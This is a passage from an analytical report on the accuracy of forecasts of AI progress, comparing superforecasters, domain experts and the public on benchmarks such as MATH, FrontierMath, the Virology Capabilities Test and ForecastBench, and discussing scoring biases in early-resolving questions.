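The MMLU forecast included a chance that nothing much would happen. Steinhardt counted six major language models since the beginning of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is

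e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%

and in that case the score would probably have stayed below about 74%. Otherwise, the trend suggested 85% and a list of likely improvements suggested 79%. The final median was 82%.

Steinhardt later checked whether the reasoning behind the accurate MATH forecast had also been right. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper, had reported the record score, using a version of GPT-4 trained further on step-by-step solutions. Steinhardt attributed about 8 points of the gain to that training and about 11 to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and subtracted a point because GPT-4 had less training specifically in mathematics. These figures are educated guesses, because OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4. Steinhardt had listed most of the causes beforehand but had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

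The same paper described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about 10 points. That gain didn't count because the researchers had used training data that the question's rules excluded. If it had counted, the score would have been near 80%, at roughly the 68th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and about 15 points above Hypermind's median.

### Whether specialists had improved

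Planned Obsolescence takes the second round as a sign that machine-learning researchers were getting better at predicting benchmark scores. Steinhardt also became more optimistic about their forecasting, partly because the XPT's AI specialists seemed to be doing better than its superforecasters. The XPT questions had not yet resolved, so Steinhardt compared both groups' forecasts with Metaculus's predictions from August 2023. The eventual results also showed the specialists to be more accurate than the superforecasters.

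Steinhardt suggested two reasons for the change. Researchers who volunteer forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't, and people think harder about a number they will have to stand by than about a casual remark. Both are plausible, but the second round was also easier. In 2021 forecasters had to predict a jump that nothing in the published scores suggested. By July 2022 the jump had just happened, and they had to judge what would follow. Forecasts from Metaculus, which is open to anyone, were as accurate as Steinhardt's with the same information.

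Hypermind's forecasters had that information too, and up to a month longer to use it. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT thought Hypermind's forecasters were less well informed, and suspected that showing them the current score had led the less knowledgeable ones to make lower forecasts. The participant also asked whether some forecasts had not been updated since 2021. If so, Hypermind's low median partly reflects people who had stopped paying attention.

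In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI expertise relative to forecasting skill when predicting AGI. Steinhardt's contest doesn't provide one even for benchmarks, since the only specialist in both rounds did worse than Hypermind's generalists in the first and better in the second.

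### Forecasts more than a year ahead

The forecasters who did well for 2023 were less accurate about later years. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for MATH was 83% for mid-2024 and 88% for mid-2025, but the best score was well above both before the end of 2024. Steinhardt's median for 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the XPT AI specialists' median, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, high enough to include the result. Steinhardt credited the wide range to practice, since people new to forecasting tend to make their ranges too narrow.

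MMLU became less useful for testing forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that after GPT-4 many leading models scored in the high 80s, close to expert level, which left little room to tell good forecasts from bad ones. They also cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions during training. Anyone forecasting scores on a benchmark like this has to predict how much of the test will leak into training data as well as how capable the models will be.

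A reader of Steinhardt's first review asked whether it would make sense to bet on faster progress than the crowd expected. For June 2023, that bet would have won against Hypermind's median on both benchmarks but lost against Metaculus on MATH. For 2025, it would have won against both Hypermind and Metaculus on MATH.

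## Forecasts of when AI would match expert virologists

In early 2025, most members of a panel of biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. In April 2025, researchers found that AI had already done so. The panel's specialists knew about biology rather than AI, so the study tests a different kind of expertise from the XPT's benchmark questions.

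### Who took part and what they forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a consortium of engineering biologists, think tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

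The experts did not need experience in AI research. Those from the AI workshops had probably followed the technology, but the institute wanted the experts mainly for their knowledge of biology and its dangers.

The survey was mostly about risk. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, either by accident or on purpose, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Participants also forecast when AI would reach each level, which gave researchers a forecast they could check.

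### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical knowledge that virologists mostly learn by working in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supported the work, says in *Latest from the FMF* that the test has 322 questions, which come with original photographs and microscope images. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) explains that a model taking the test reads about an experiment that needs troubleshooting and has to identify which of several factors matter. It gets one attempt, with no follow-up conversation and no practical work.

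The questions are hard even for specialists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the questions without images and gives human experts' accuracy on them as 21.1%. (It counts 279 questions in the full test instead of 322.) SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions, and Cai says the virologists work within their own narrow areas.

Matching one virologist was therefore a fairly low bar, and according to Cai, OpenAI's GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist. The forecasting question was about matching the best of five teams, which is a much higher bar. The top score among five is usually partly luck, so it was probably higher than even a very good team could achieve consistently.

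### A forecast overtaken before publication

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Nobody seems to have known then how well a team of virologists would do on the test. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant, awarded in March 2025, to measure how a group of experts performed on it. Participants therefore had to guess the team's score as well as when AI would match it.

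OpenAI's o3 was the model that matched expert virologists on the test. OpenAI (2025) published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, on 16 April, and the Forecasting Research Institute dates the test result to the same month. The institute's working paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, came out on 1 July. It reported that the median respondent expected AI to reach this level after 2030 and that AI had already done so.

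By then, nobody could use the forecast to prepare for the event. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so a model able to pass the test probably existed while respondents were still filling in the survey. They had misjudged what AI could already do, perhaps more than how fast it would improve. The XPT forecasters made the same kind of mistake about the cost of GPT-4.

The virology result is only weak evidence that the participants underestimated the speed of progress, because they may instead have underestimated how capable AI already was. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI scores 20 points on a test, the best team scores 40, and AI gains 4 points a year. The forecaster will expect AI to catch up in five years. If AI already scores 40, that forecast is off by five years, even if 4 points a year is exactly right.

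### Whether participants could have known

The forecasters could not have looked up the answer. TIME reports that they did not know that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-wrote the study, was testing AI systems for this ability.

But there were public signs that AI was close to matching experts. On 5 December 2024, around the time the survey began, OpenAI (2024) published the system card for its o1 models. OpenAI reported that every model it tried beat the median expert's 57% on a different multiple-choice test, though none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the earlier o1-preview model scored about as well on a biology benchmark as experts who could use Google.

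A participant who knew these results would have placed AI between a typical expert and a good group of experts. Nobody had measured the remaining gap on the VCT, so closing it might still have taken years. But AI had quickly gone from mediocre to excellent scores on the XPT benchmarks, so a forecaster should have seen a substantial chance that AI would close the gap within the next year or two. A median after 2030 means that at least half the respondents thought AI would more likely than not need more than five years.

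Biologists had no particular reason to read the technical appendices of AI companies' reports, and the superforecasters may not have read them either. Knowledge of virology could even have misled the experts, because they knew how long people take to learn to troubleshoot experiments and may have assumed that it would be as hard for AI.

Knowing more about AI might not have helped much. In another survey, where most respondents had some experience in AI, the median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its declared risk level for biological and similar weapons to "high" in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI did so.

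### No clear winner between the groups

The institute's summary describes experts and superforecasters as making the same mistake but gives no separate median date for each group. The median for all 68 respondents doesn't show whether both groups' medians were after 2030. The overall median falls after 2030 if 35 people chose a later date, and those 35 could be all 22 superforecasters and 13 of the 46 experts, or 35 experts and no superforecasters.

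Separate medians for the two groups would still be weak evidence about which forecasts better, because they would cover only one event. If one group had predicted 2031 and the other 2036, the first would have been closer, but both would have been badly wrong about an event that happened in April 2025.

### Whether the risk estimates rose

If AI had already matched the virologists, the experts' answers seemed to imply that the risk of a human-caused epidemic was five times as high as they had thought. TIME put that conclusion in its headline.

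That doesn't quite follow, because the participants were imagining a world in which AI passed the test by early 2026, which most of them thought unlikely. They may have expected AI in that world to be better at many other things too, including helping people in a real laboratory, and a model that passes the test without those other abilities is less alarming.

The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they said they would. Neither of two later projects is quite that follow-up. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) tracks biological risk every week, but its forecasts come from AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people that the institute began planning in August 2025,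 four months after the virology result.

Parry and colleagues asked how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the first survey's baseline, although AI had since met the condition that the first panel said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The second survey's wider definition should, if anything, have raised the figure. The panels differed, and some members of the second may not have heard about the test result. Still, the unchanged figure is a reason to doubt that experts revise their estimates as much as they predict they will.

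### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The second survey also produced a clearer comparison between superforecasters and specialists. Its 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. About half could use the internet but not AI, and the rest could use both. Only five of the 76 people without AI and four of the 77 with it finished all three core tasks, which was the study's main measure.

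| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups expected too much, and the superforecasters were closest. Parry and colleagues also scored respondents on 12 questions with known answers. Of the 15 most accurate respondents, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If the groups had been equally accurate, about three of the 15 would have been virologists.

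The sample is small. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents at random, the three groups ranked in the same order in more than 75% of cases, but the difference between superforecasters and all the experts together was not statistically significant. The researchers think forecasting skill may be more useful than subject knowledge for predicting trials like this, but they don't regard one noisy result as proof.

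The virologists' biggest mistake also had little to do with AI. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed without it, more than four times the actual share. Subtracting the first column from the second gives a rough idea of how much each group thought AI would add. The figure is 10 percentage points for the virologists and 8 for the superforecasters, almost the same. In relative terms, the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to rise by only a third. (These are differences between medians, which can differ from what a typical member of the group expected.)

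The trial can't show which of those relative effects was more accurate. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues later pooled evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI increased success on the core tasks by about 32%. That is almost exactly what the virologists' medians imply, but the estimate's range runs from a 31% fall to a 135% rise. The superforecasters clearly made better predictions of how many beginners would succeed, but it is much less clear that they had a better understanding of how much AI would contribute.

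Taken with the virology test, the trial shows that forecasters can underestimate how well AI will do on a benchmark while overestimating how well it will do in practice. Hong and colleagues point out that tests like the VCT don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a beginner can get useful answers from a model and act on them. SecureBio also calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. Forecasters who answered "after 2030" because they were picturing a competent laboratory adviser were wrong about the question as written, but may have been less wrong about that ability.

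Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Most lowered their forecasts for future trials. The median respondent now expected that if researchers repeated the study with newer models, 7% of beginners with AI would finish the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

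## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends new questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly every month. It has far more AI specialists than the XPT had, and some of its questions have deadlines only months away. AI has already passed several of the levels the panel forecast, in some cases years earlier than predicted. But the experts and superforecasters gave such similar answers to most questions that the results so far are weak evidence of which group is more accurate.

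### The panel and its questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Type of expert | Number | Background |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy experts | 119 | Mostly staff of think tanks and research institutes |
| Computer scientists | 76 | Just over half are professors |
| AI industry employees | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
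| Economists | 68 | Most are professors |

Fewer than half of these experts work in computer science or the AI industry. An economist who studies how technology affects wages may know a lot about one LEAP question but very little about another on a mathematics benchmark. LEAP's "median expert" therefore differs from the XPT's median AI specialist.

The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters qualified through the IARPA tournament, and the others through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most of the public participants had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies, so they probably had more practice at forecasting than most people.

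Some kinds of expert were more willing to join than others. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of participants in the first survey, while employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of participants. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, which hardly changed the results. However, weighting can't correct the results if the laboratory employees who declined knew things that those who accepted did not.

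Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. Some ask for the probability of an event and others for a single best estimate. For many quantities, panellists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning in writing.

Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and participants can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. Despite their lower pay, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes, or about eight minutes per question.

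One LEAP question drew criticism for how the institute reported the answers. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that these are different, since someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed the wording in one of its documents but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

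### Forecasts that AI has already passed

Murphy and colleagues planned to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolved, and the results so far allow a partial check. Several of them come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and joined LEAP as a panellist that August. Todd therefore has an interest in the result of the comparison, although the post also includes criticism of Todd's own forecasts.

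| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | 14% | below 23% | below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
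| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% | similar to experts | not given | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | not given | $90 billion | not given | $100 billion by July 2026 |

**FrontierMath** is a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. LEAP's question covers the three easier tiers, which range from very hard undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist. Eight teams of strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, with internet access, averaged 19% on 23 of the problems in four and a half hours. The best AI score was also 19% when the panellists made their forecasts in the summer of 2025.

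The experts' forecast for the end of 2025 missed by a fairly small amount. The best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the median expert's 75th percentile was 41.3%. The longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. By September 2026 AI had scored 94%, above the median expert's 75th percentile of 93% for the end of 2030.

Extending the recent trend would have produced only slightly better forecasts. The best score had risen by 18 points in the ten months before April 2025. At that rate it would have reached about 34% at the end of 2025, which is closer to the result than the experts' median was, and 50% in September 2026, which is still 44 points too low. Some panellists had wrongly argued that the fastest progress was already over. Others pointed out that models trained to reason at length before answering were still new and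 likely to improve quickly.

**LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard)** is a small set of difficult programming problems that changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the median expert's forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the forecast for 2030.

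The 33% and Todd's 53% are compatible. GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, or 33%, and the institute treated that score as the minimum for the 2026 question. A score of 53% would mean solving eight, and a stronger system or a different set of problems could account for the difference.

The forecasts were too low, but the percentages make the size of the error look more certain than it is. With only 15 problems, each one is worth almost 7 points. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had each solved just one problem, but had solved three different ones between them. GPT-5.2's five therefore added only two to the number that some AI system could solve. If the 15 problems are treated as a random sample, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 points. The record is also the highest of many models' scores, so it is more likely to have benefited from luck.

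**METR's time horizon** measures the length of the software tasks a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to do it. An 80% time horizon of three hours means the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert three hours, however long the model takes.

Panellists answered this question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts for the end of the year were only slightly higher than Mythos's result. Todd had predicted about six hours and thought in October that this was on track. A six-hour result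 would be well above every group's median.

The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. These dates fit poorly with the groups' forecasts for 2026. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert therefore seems to have expected progress to slow sharply as soon as 2026 was over. (The two medians may come from different people, so no single expert need have believed both.)

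**AI-assisted work** is the share of all US work hours in which people say they used generative AI. It was 5.7% at the end of 2025, higher than the experts' forecast of 4% but within the median expert's middle range of 2.5% to 6%. LEAP had given the experts a wrong starting figure of 2% for September 2024, taken from an early version of a study. A later version put the share at roughly 4.1% that November. The experts therefore overestimated growth, because they expected the share to double and the corrected figures show it rising by about 40%.

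**Annualised revenue** is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the two companies' combined figure to be $90 billion at the end of 2026, and that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue can fall, so the July figure doesn't determine the December one. Todd's own median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue was $225 billion, which looked too high by October.

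### The Millennium Prize question

In the second survey, LEAP asked when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem". The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. By the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The three groups' forecasts were largely similar for all three dates. The experts disagreed widely among themselves:

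| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts | Median expert | Highest quarter | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% or less | 10% | 20% or more | 45% or more |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more | 65% or more |
| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more | 95% or more |

In September 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Todd says formal validation could take several years. The median expert had given a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, or about 5% by September 2026 if that chance is spread evenly over the period. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off". The panel was still much closer than the AI researchers in an earlier survey, whose median date was about 2054.

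The experts' nearer forecasts are almost exactly what someone would get by assuming that AI changed nothing about the speed of mathematics. One problem solved in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one between September 2025 and the end of 2027 is

1 − e^(−0.04 × 2.3) ≈ 9%

and the chance by the end of 2030 is 19%. The experts gave 10% and 20%. To get those figures from the historical rate, one also has to assume that AI would contribute substantially to any solution. For 2040 the same calculation gives 46%, so the median expert's 60% did allow for some acceleration later.

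Panellists who gave low probabilities often cited that record. They also argued that solving the problems would require new concepts, while language models mostly recombined known techniques. A mathematician on the panel thought any new results from current AI would be very easy for the best people in the field. Several doubted that success at the International Mathematical Olympiad was relevant, since its problems have known solutions and can be solved in an afternoon.

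Panellists who gave high probabilities pointed to the Olympiad and FrontierMath results and to the fact that proofs can be checked. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and expected to finish within 12 to 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. More sceptical panellists gave little weight to company announcements, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

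Taking Hassabis's remark seriously would have produced a better forecast, even though OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, published the solution. The solution came only about two months after the end of the period Hassabis had given. His remark was public and specific, and Google DeepMind had about 20 people working on the problem. A panellist who distrusted the company's schedule could still have put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 well above 10%.

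Under LEAP's rules, the official answer is "No" unless the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution probably could not have been found without it.

That could give a good score to forecasters who were wrong about AI's abilities. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and it took more than seven for the Poincaré conjecture. Some panellists thought this made a "Yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. But LEAP's rules require only a report that a solution exists, which could come long before a prize. If the institute stays silent until the end of 2027, someone who gave 3% because they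 thought AI couldn't do such mathematics will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009, even if the solution that OpenAI published 15 months earlier is correct.

The panel underestimated what AI would be able to do, whatever the official result, unless the solution turns out to be wrong. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, said in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the question had not felt harder than others. He added that a question's difficulty depends on how accurate people turn out to be.

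### When AI would match superforecasters

In LEAP's fifth survey, published in February 2026, panellists predicted when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this benchmark, which scores AI systems' forecasts of real events and compares them with forecasts the institute collected from superforecasters in 2024. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

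The superforecasters expected the fastest progress, but many of them doubted that it would mean much. Their forecast of 2028 was for a result on one benchmark, ForecastBench, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects their reservations about it. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where an AI system can quickly look up past values. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the mark by luck.

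In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether superforecasters were more accurate than this system gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the measured one would be common even if the two were equally accurate. The same test gave p-values of about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

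ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are about statistics such as share prices or economic indicators, and market questions come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. AI had caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, where Good Judgment had reported a large human lead earlier in the year.

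The comparison is indirect because today's AI systems answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024. The institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 in 2024 on questions where a standard method scored 0.12, and an AI system now scores 0.10 on questions where that method scores 0.14. Both beat the standard method by 0.04, so they count as equally good. This is fair only if a lead of 0.04 is as hard to achieve on the new questions as on the old ones. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

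Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives this problem more weight. It objects that the institute compared AI systems that kept improving with a single set of forecasts from July 2024, which superforecasters made mostly alone and had little chance to revise. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and the Good Judgment Project's experiments showed that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also thinks some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

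Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute had found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. A system that repeats the market price is as accurate as the market but adds no information. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on it. Superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut in September 2025, while the market put the probability in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but the Brier scores for forecasts of 100% and 92% differ by only 0.0064, so one such decision is very little evidence that they forecast better than the market.

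Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complains that the benchmark is unfair to superforecasters but doesn't mention that they benefited from pooling. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the human standard is the median of many people's forecasts. The superforecasters did, however, miss the benefits of teamwork.

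Comparisons with newer human forecasts suggest that AI may have come close to matching human forecasters but not fully matched them. In *FutureEval spring results*, ten professional forecasters for Metaculus still beat the best AI systems on 99 questions from 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, extrapolated a trend to estimate that AI would match the best people in about six months. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. This would address the objection about the old baseline, but not the one about teamwork.

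LEAP's question was about AI beating the human standard, and the institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. Still, the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 looks closest so far. This is only weak evidence that generalists are better at predicting AI, because superforecasters were arguably the domain experts on this question. They knew how good superforecasters are and how much of ForecastBench consists of looking things up.

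### How far experts and superforecasters agree

Murphy and colleagues compared experts and superforecasters on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on 69% of the forecasts. Experts expected more progress on 26%, and superforecasters did on 4%. The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, with each date and percentile counted as a separate forecast, so the same disagreement can be counted several times.

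The lack of a significant difference is partly a matter of numbers. If one expert and one superforecaster are picked at random, the expert is more likely to have the higher forecast by 9.8 percentage points on average, or roughly 55% against 45%. With 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, as in the second survey, the standard error of that gap is about

√(336 / (3 × 277 × 58)) ≈ 0.083

or 8.3 points. A gap has to reach about 16 points before it counts as significant. The average gap is smaller than that, so many of the forecasts that count as agreement could hide a modest but real difference.

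Some medians for later dates differ a great deal:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 7% | 6% | similar to experts |
| Capacity of the largest data centres worldwide, end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts | 83 gigawatts |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new US drug sales, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

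The experts' forecasts exceeded the superforecasters' by the most on self-driving cars, which provided 0.27% of trips in late 2024. Experts who gave high forecasts noted that Waymo was more than doubling its service every year. Mayland expected the technology to be ready well before it spread, because companies would have to deal with regulations city by city. In the forecasts about drugs, the superforecasters expected almost twice as much from AI as the experts did.

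Experts' tendency to expect more from AI than superforecasters do also seems to have weakened. In the first and eighth surveys, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap fell by more than half. In the eighth survey, the median year for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The superforecasters also expected the eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts did.

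In the XPT, AI specialists had clearly expected more progress than superforecasters. This may have changed partly because LEAP gives everyone the latest results and other background with each question. Many superforecasters in 2022 seem not to have known about Minerva's score on MATH, whereas a LEAP panellist would almost certainly see an equivalent result. The wider range of experts may also have contributed, although Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy experts. By 2025, superforecasters had also seen how inaccurate earlier forecasts had been.

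LEAP supports Todd's conclusion that the public underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, but not the conclusion that superforecasters did too. The experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts on FrontierMath, and both groups were wrong. Their median forecasts of the time horizon for 2026 were six minutes apart.

### Why fast progress is scored first

Almost every LEAP result so far shows forecasters underestimating AI progress. Some of this pattern would appear even if the panel's forecasts were well calibrated, because questions can resolve years earlier when progress is fast than when it is slow.

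Suppose forecasters correctly give each of ten breakthroughs a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2030. On average, two will happen. If one comes in 2026, it is the only question with an answer, and the forecasters score a terrible 0.64 on it. The breakthroughs that won't happen can't count in the forecasters' favour until the deadline. By then, with two successes and eight failures, their average score will be

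0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

which is the best anyone could expect without knowing more about the individual breakthroughs. The forecasts were right from the start, but anyone who had checked in 2026 would have thought them far too cautious.

The same thing happens with benchmark records, which can only rise. Once AI has scored 94% on FrontierMath, a forecast of 75% for 2030 is certain to be too low. But a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the end of 2030, because AI might still reach it. A list of forecasts that AI has already passed will therefore contain only underestimates.

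One remedy is to count only questions whose deadline has passed. Among the forecasts discussed here, only those for FrontierMath and AI-assisted work at the end of 2025 qualify. Both medians were too low, but both results fell within the range that the median expert had given a 50% chance. A full count would also need the other questions LEAP asked for the same date, including those on the scores of models that anyone can download. On this small sample the experts look somewhat too cautious, but much less so than the early crossings suggest.

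The early crossings are still evidence of forecasting errors on particular questions, although picking those questions out afterwards makes such errors look more common than they are. For example, the median expert gave at most a 25% chance that AI would score above 93% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and AI did so more than four years before that deadline.

Forecasts of a quantity in a particular year can't be scored until that year's figure is known, whatever the trend so far. The median expert expected private investment in AI to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $200 billion in 2027 and $260 billion in 2030. Superforecasters gave similar figures, and the public expected $160 billion and $183 billion. One panellist calculated that adding the same amount each year would give $242 billion and $355 billion, so all three groups expected growth to slow. Their forecasts will be too low if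 it doesn't, but could still be too high if investment collapses. The forecasts for self-driving cars and AI-discovered drugs, where progress depends on regulators as well as on better models, also have their first deadlines in 2027.

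## Surveys of AI specialists scored without a superforecaster panel

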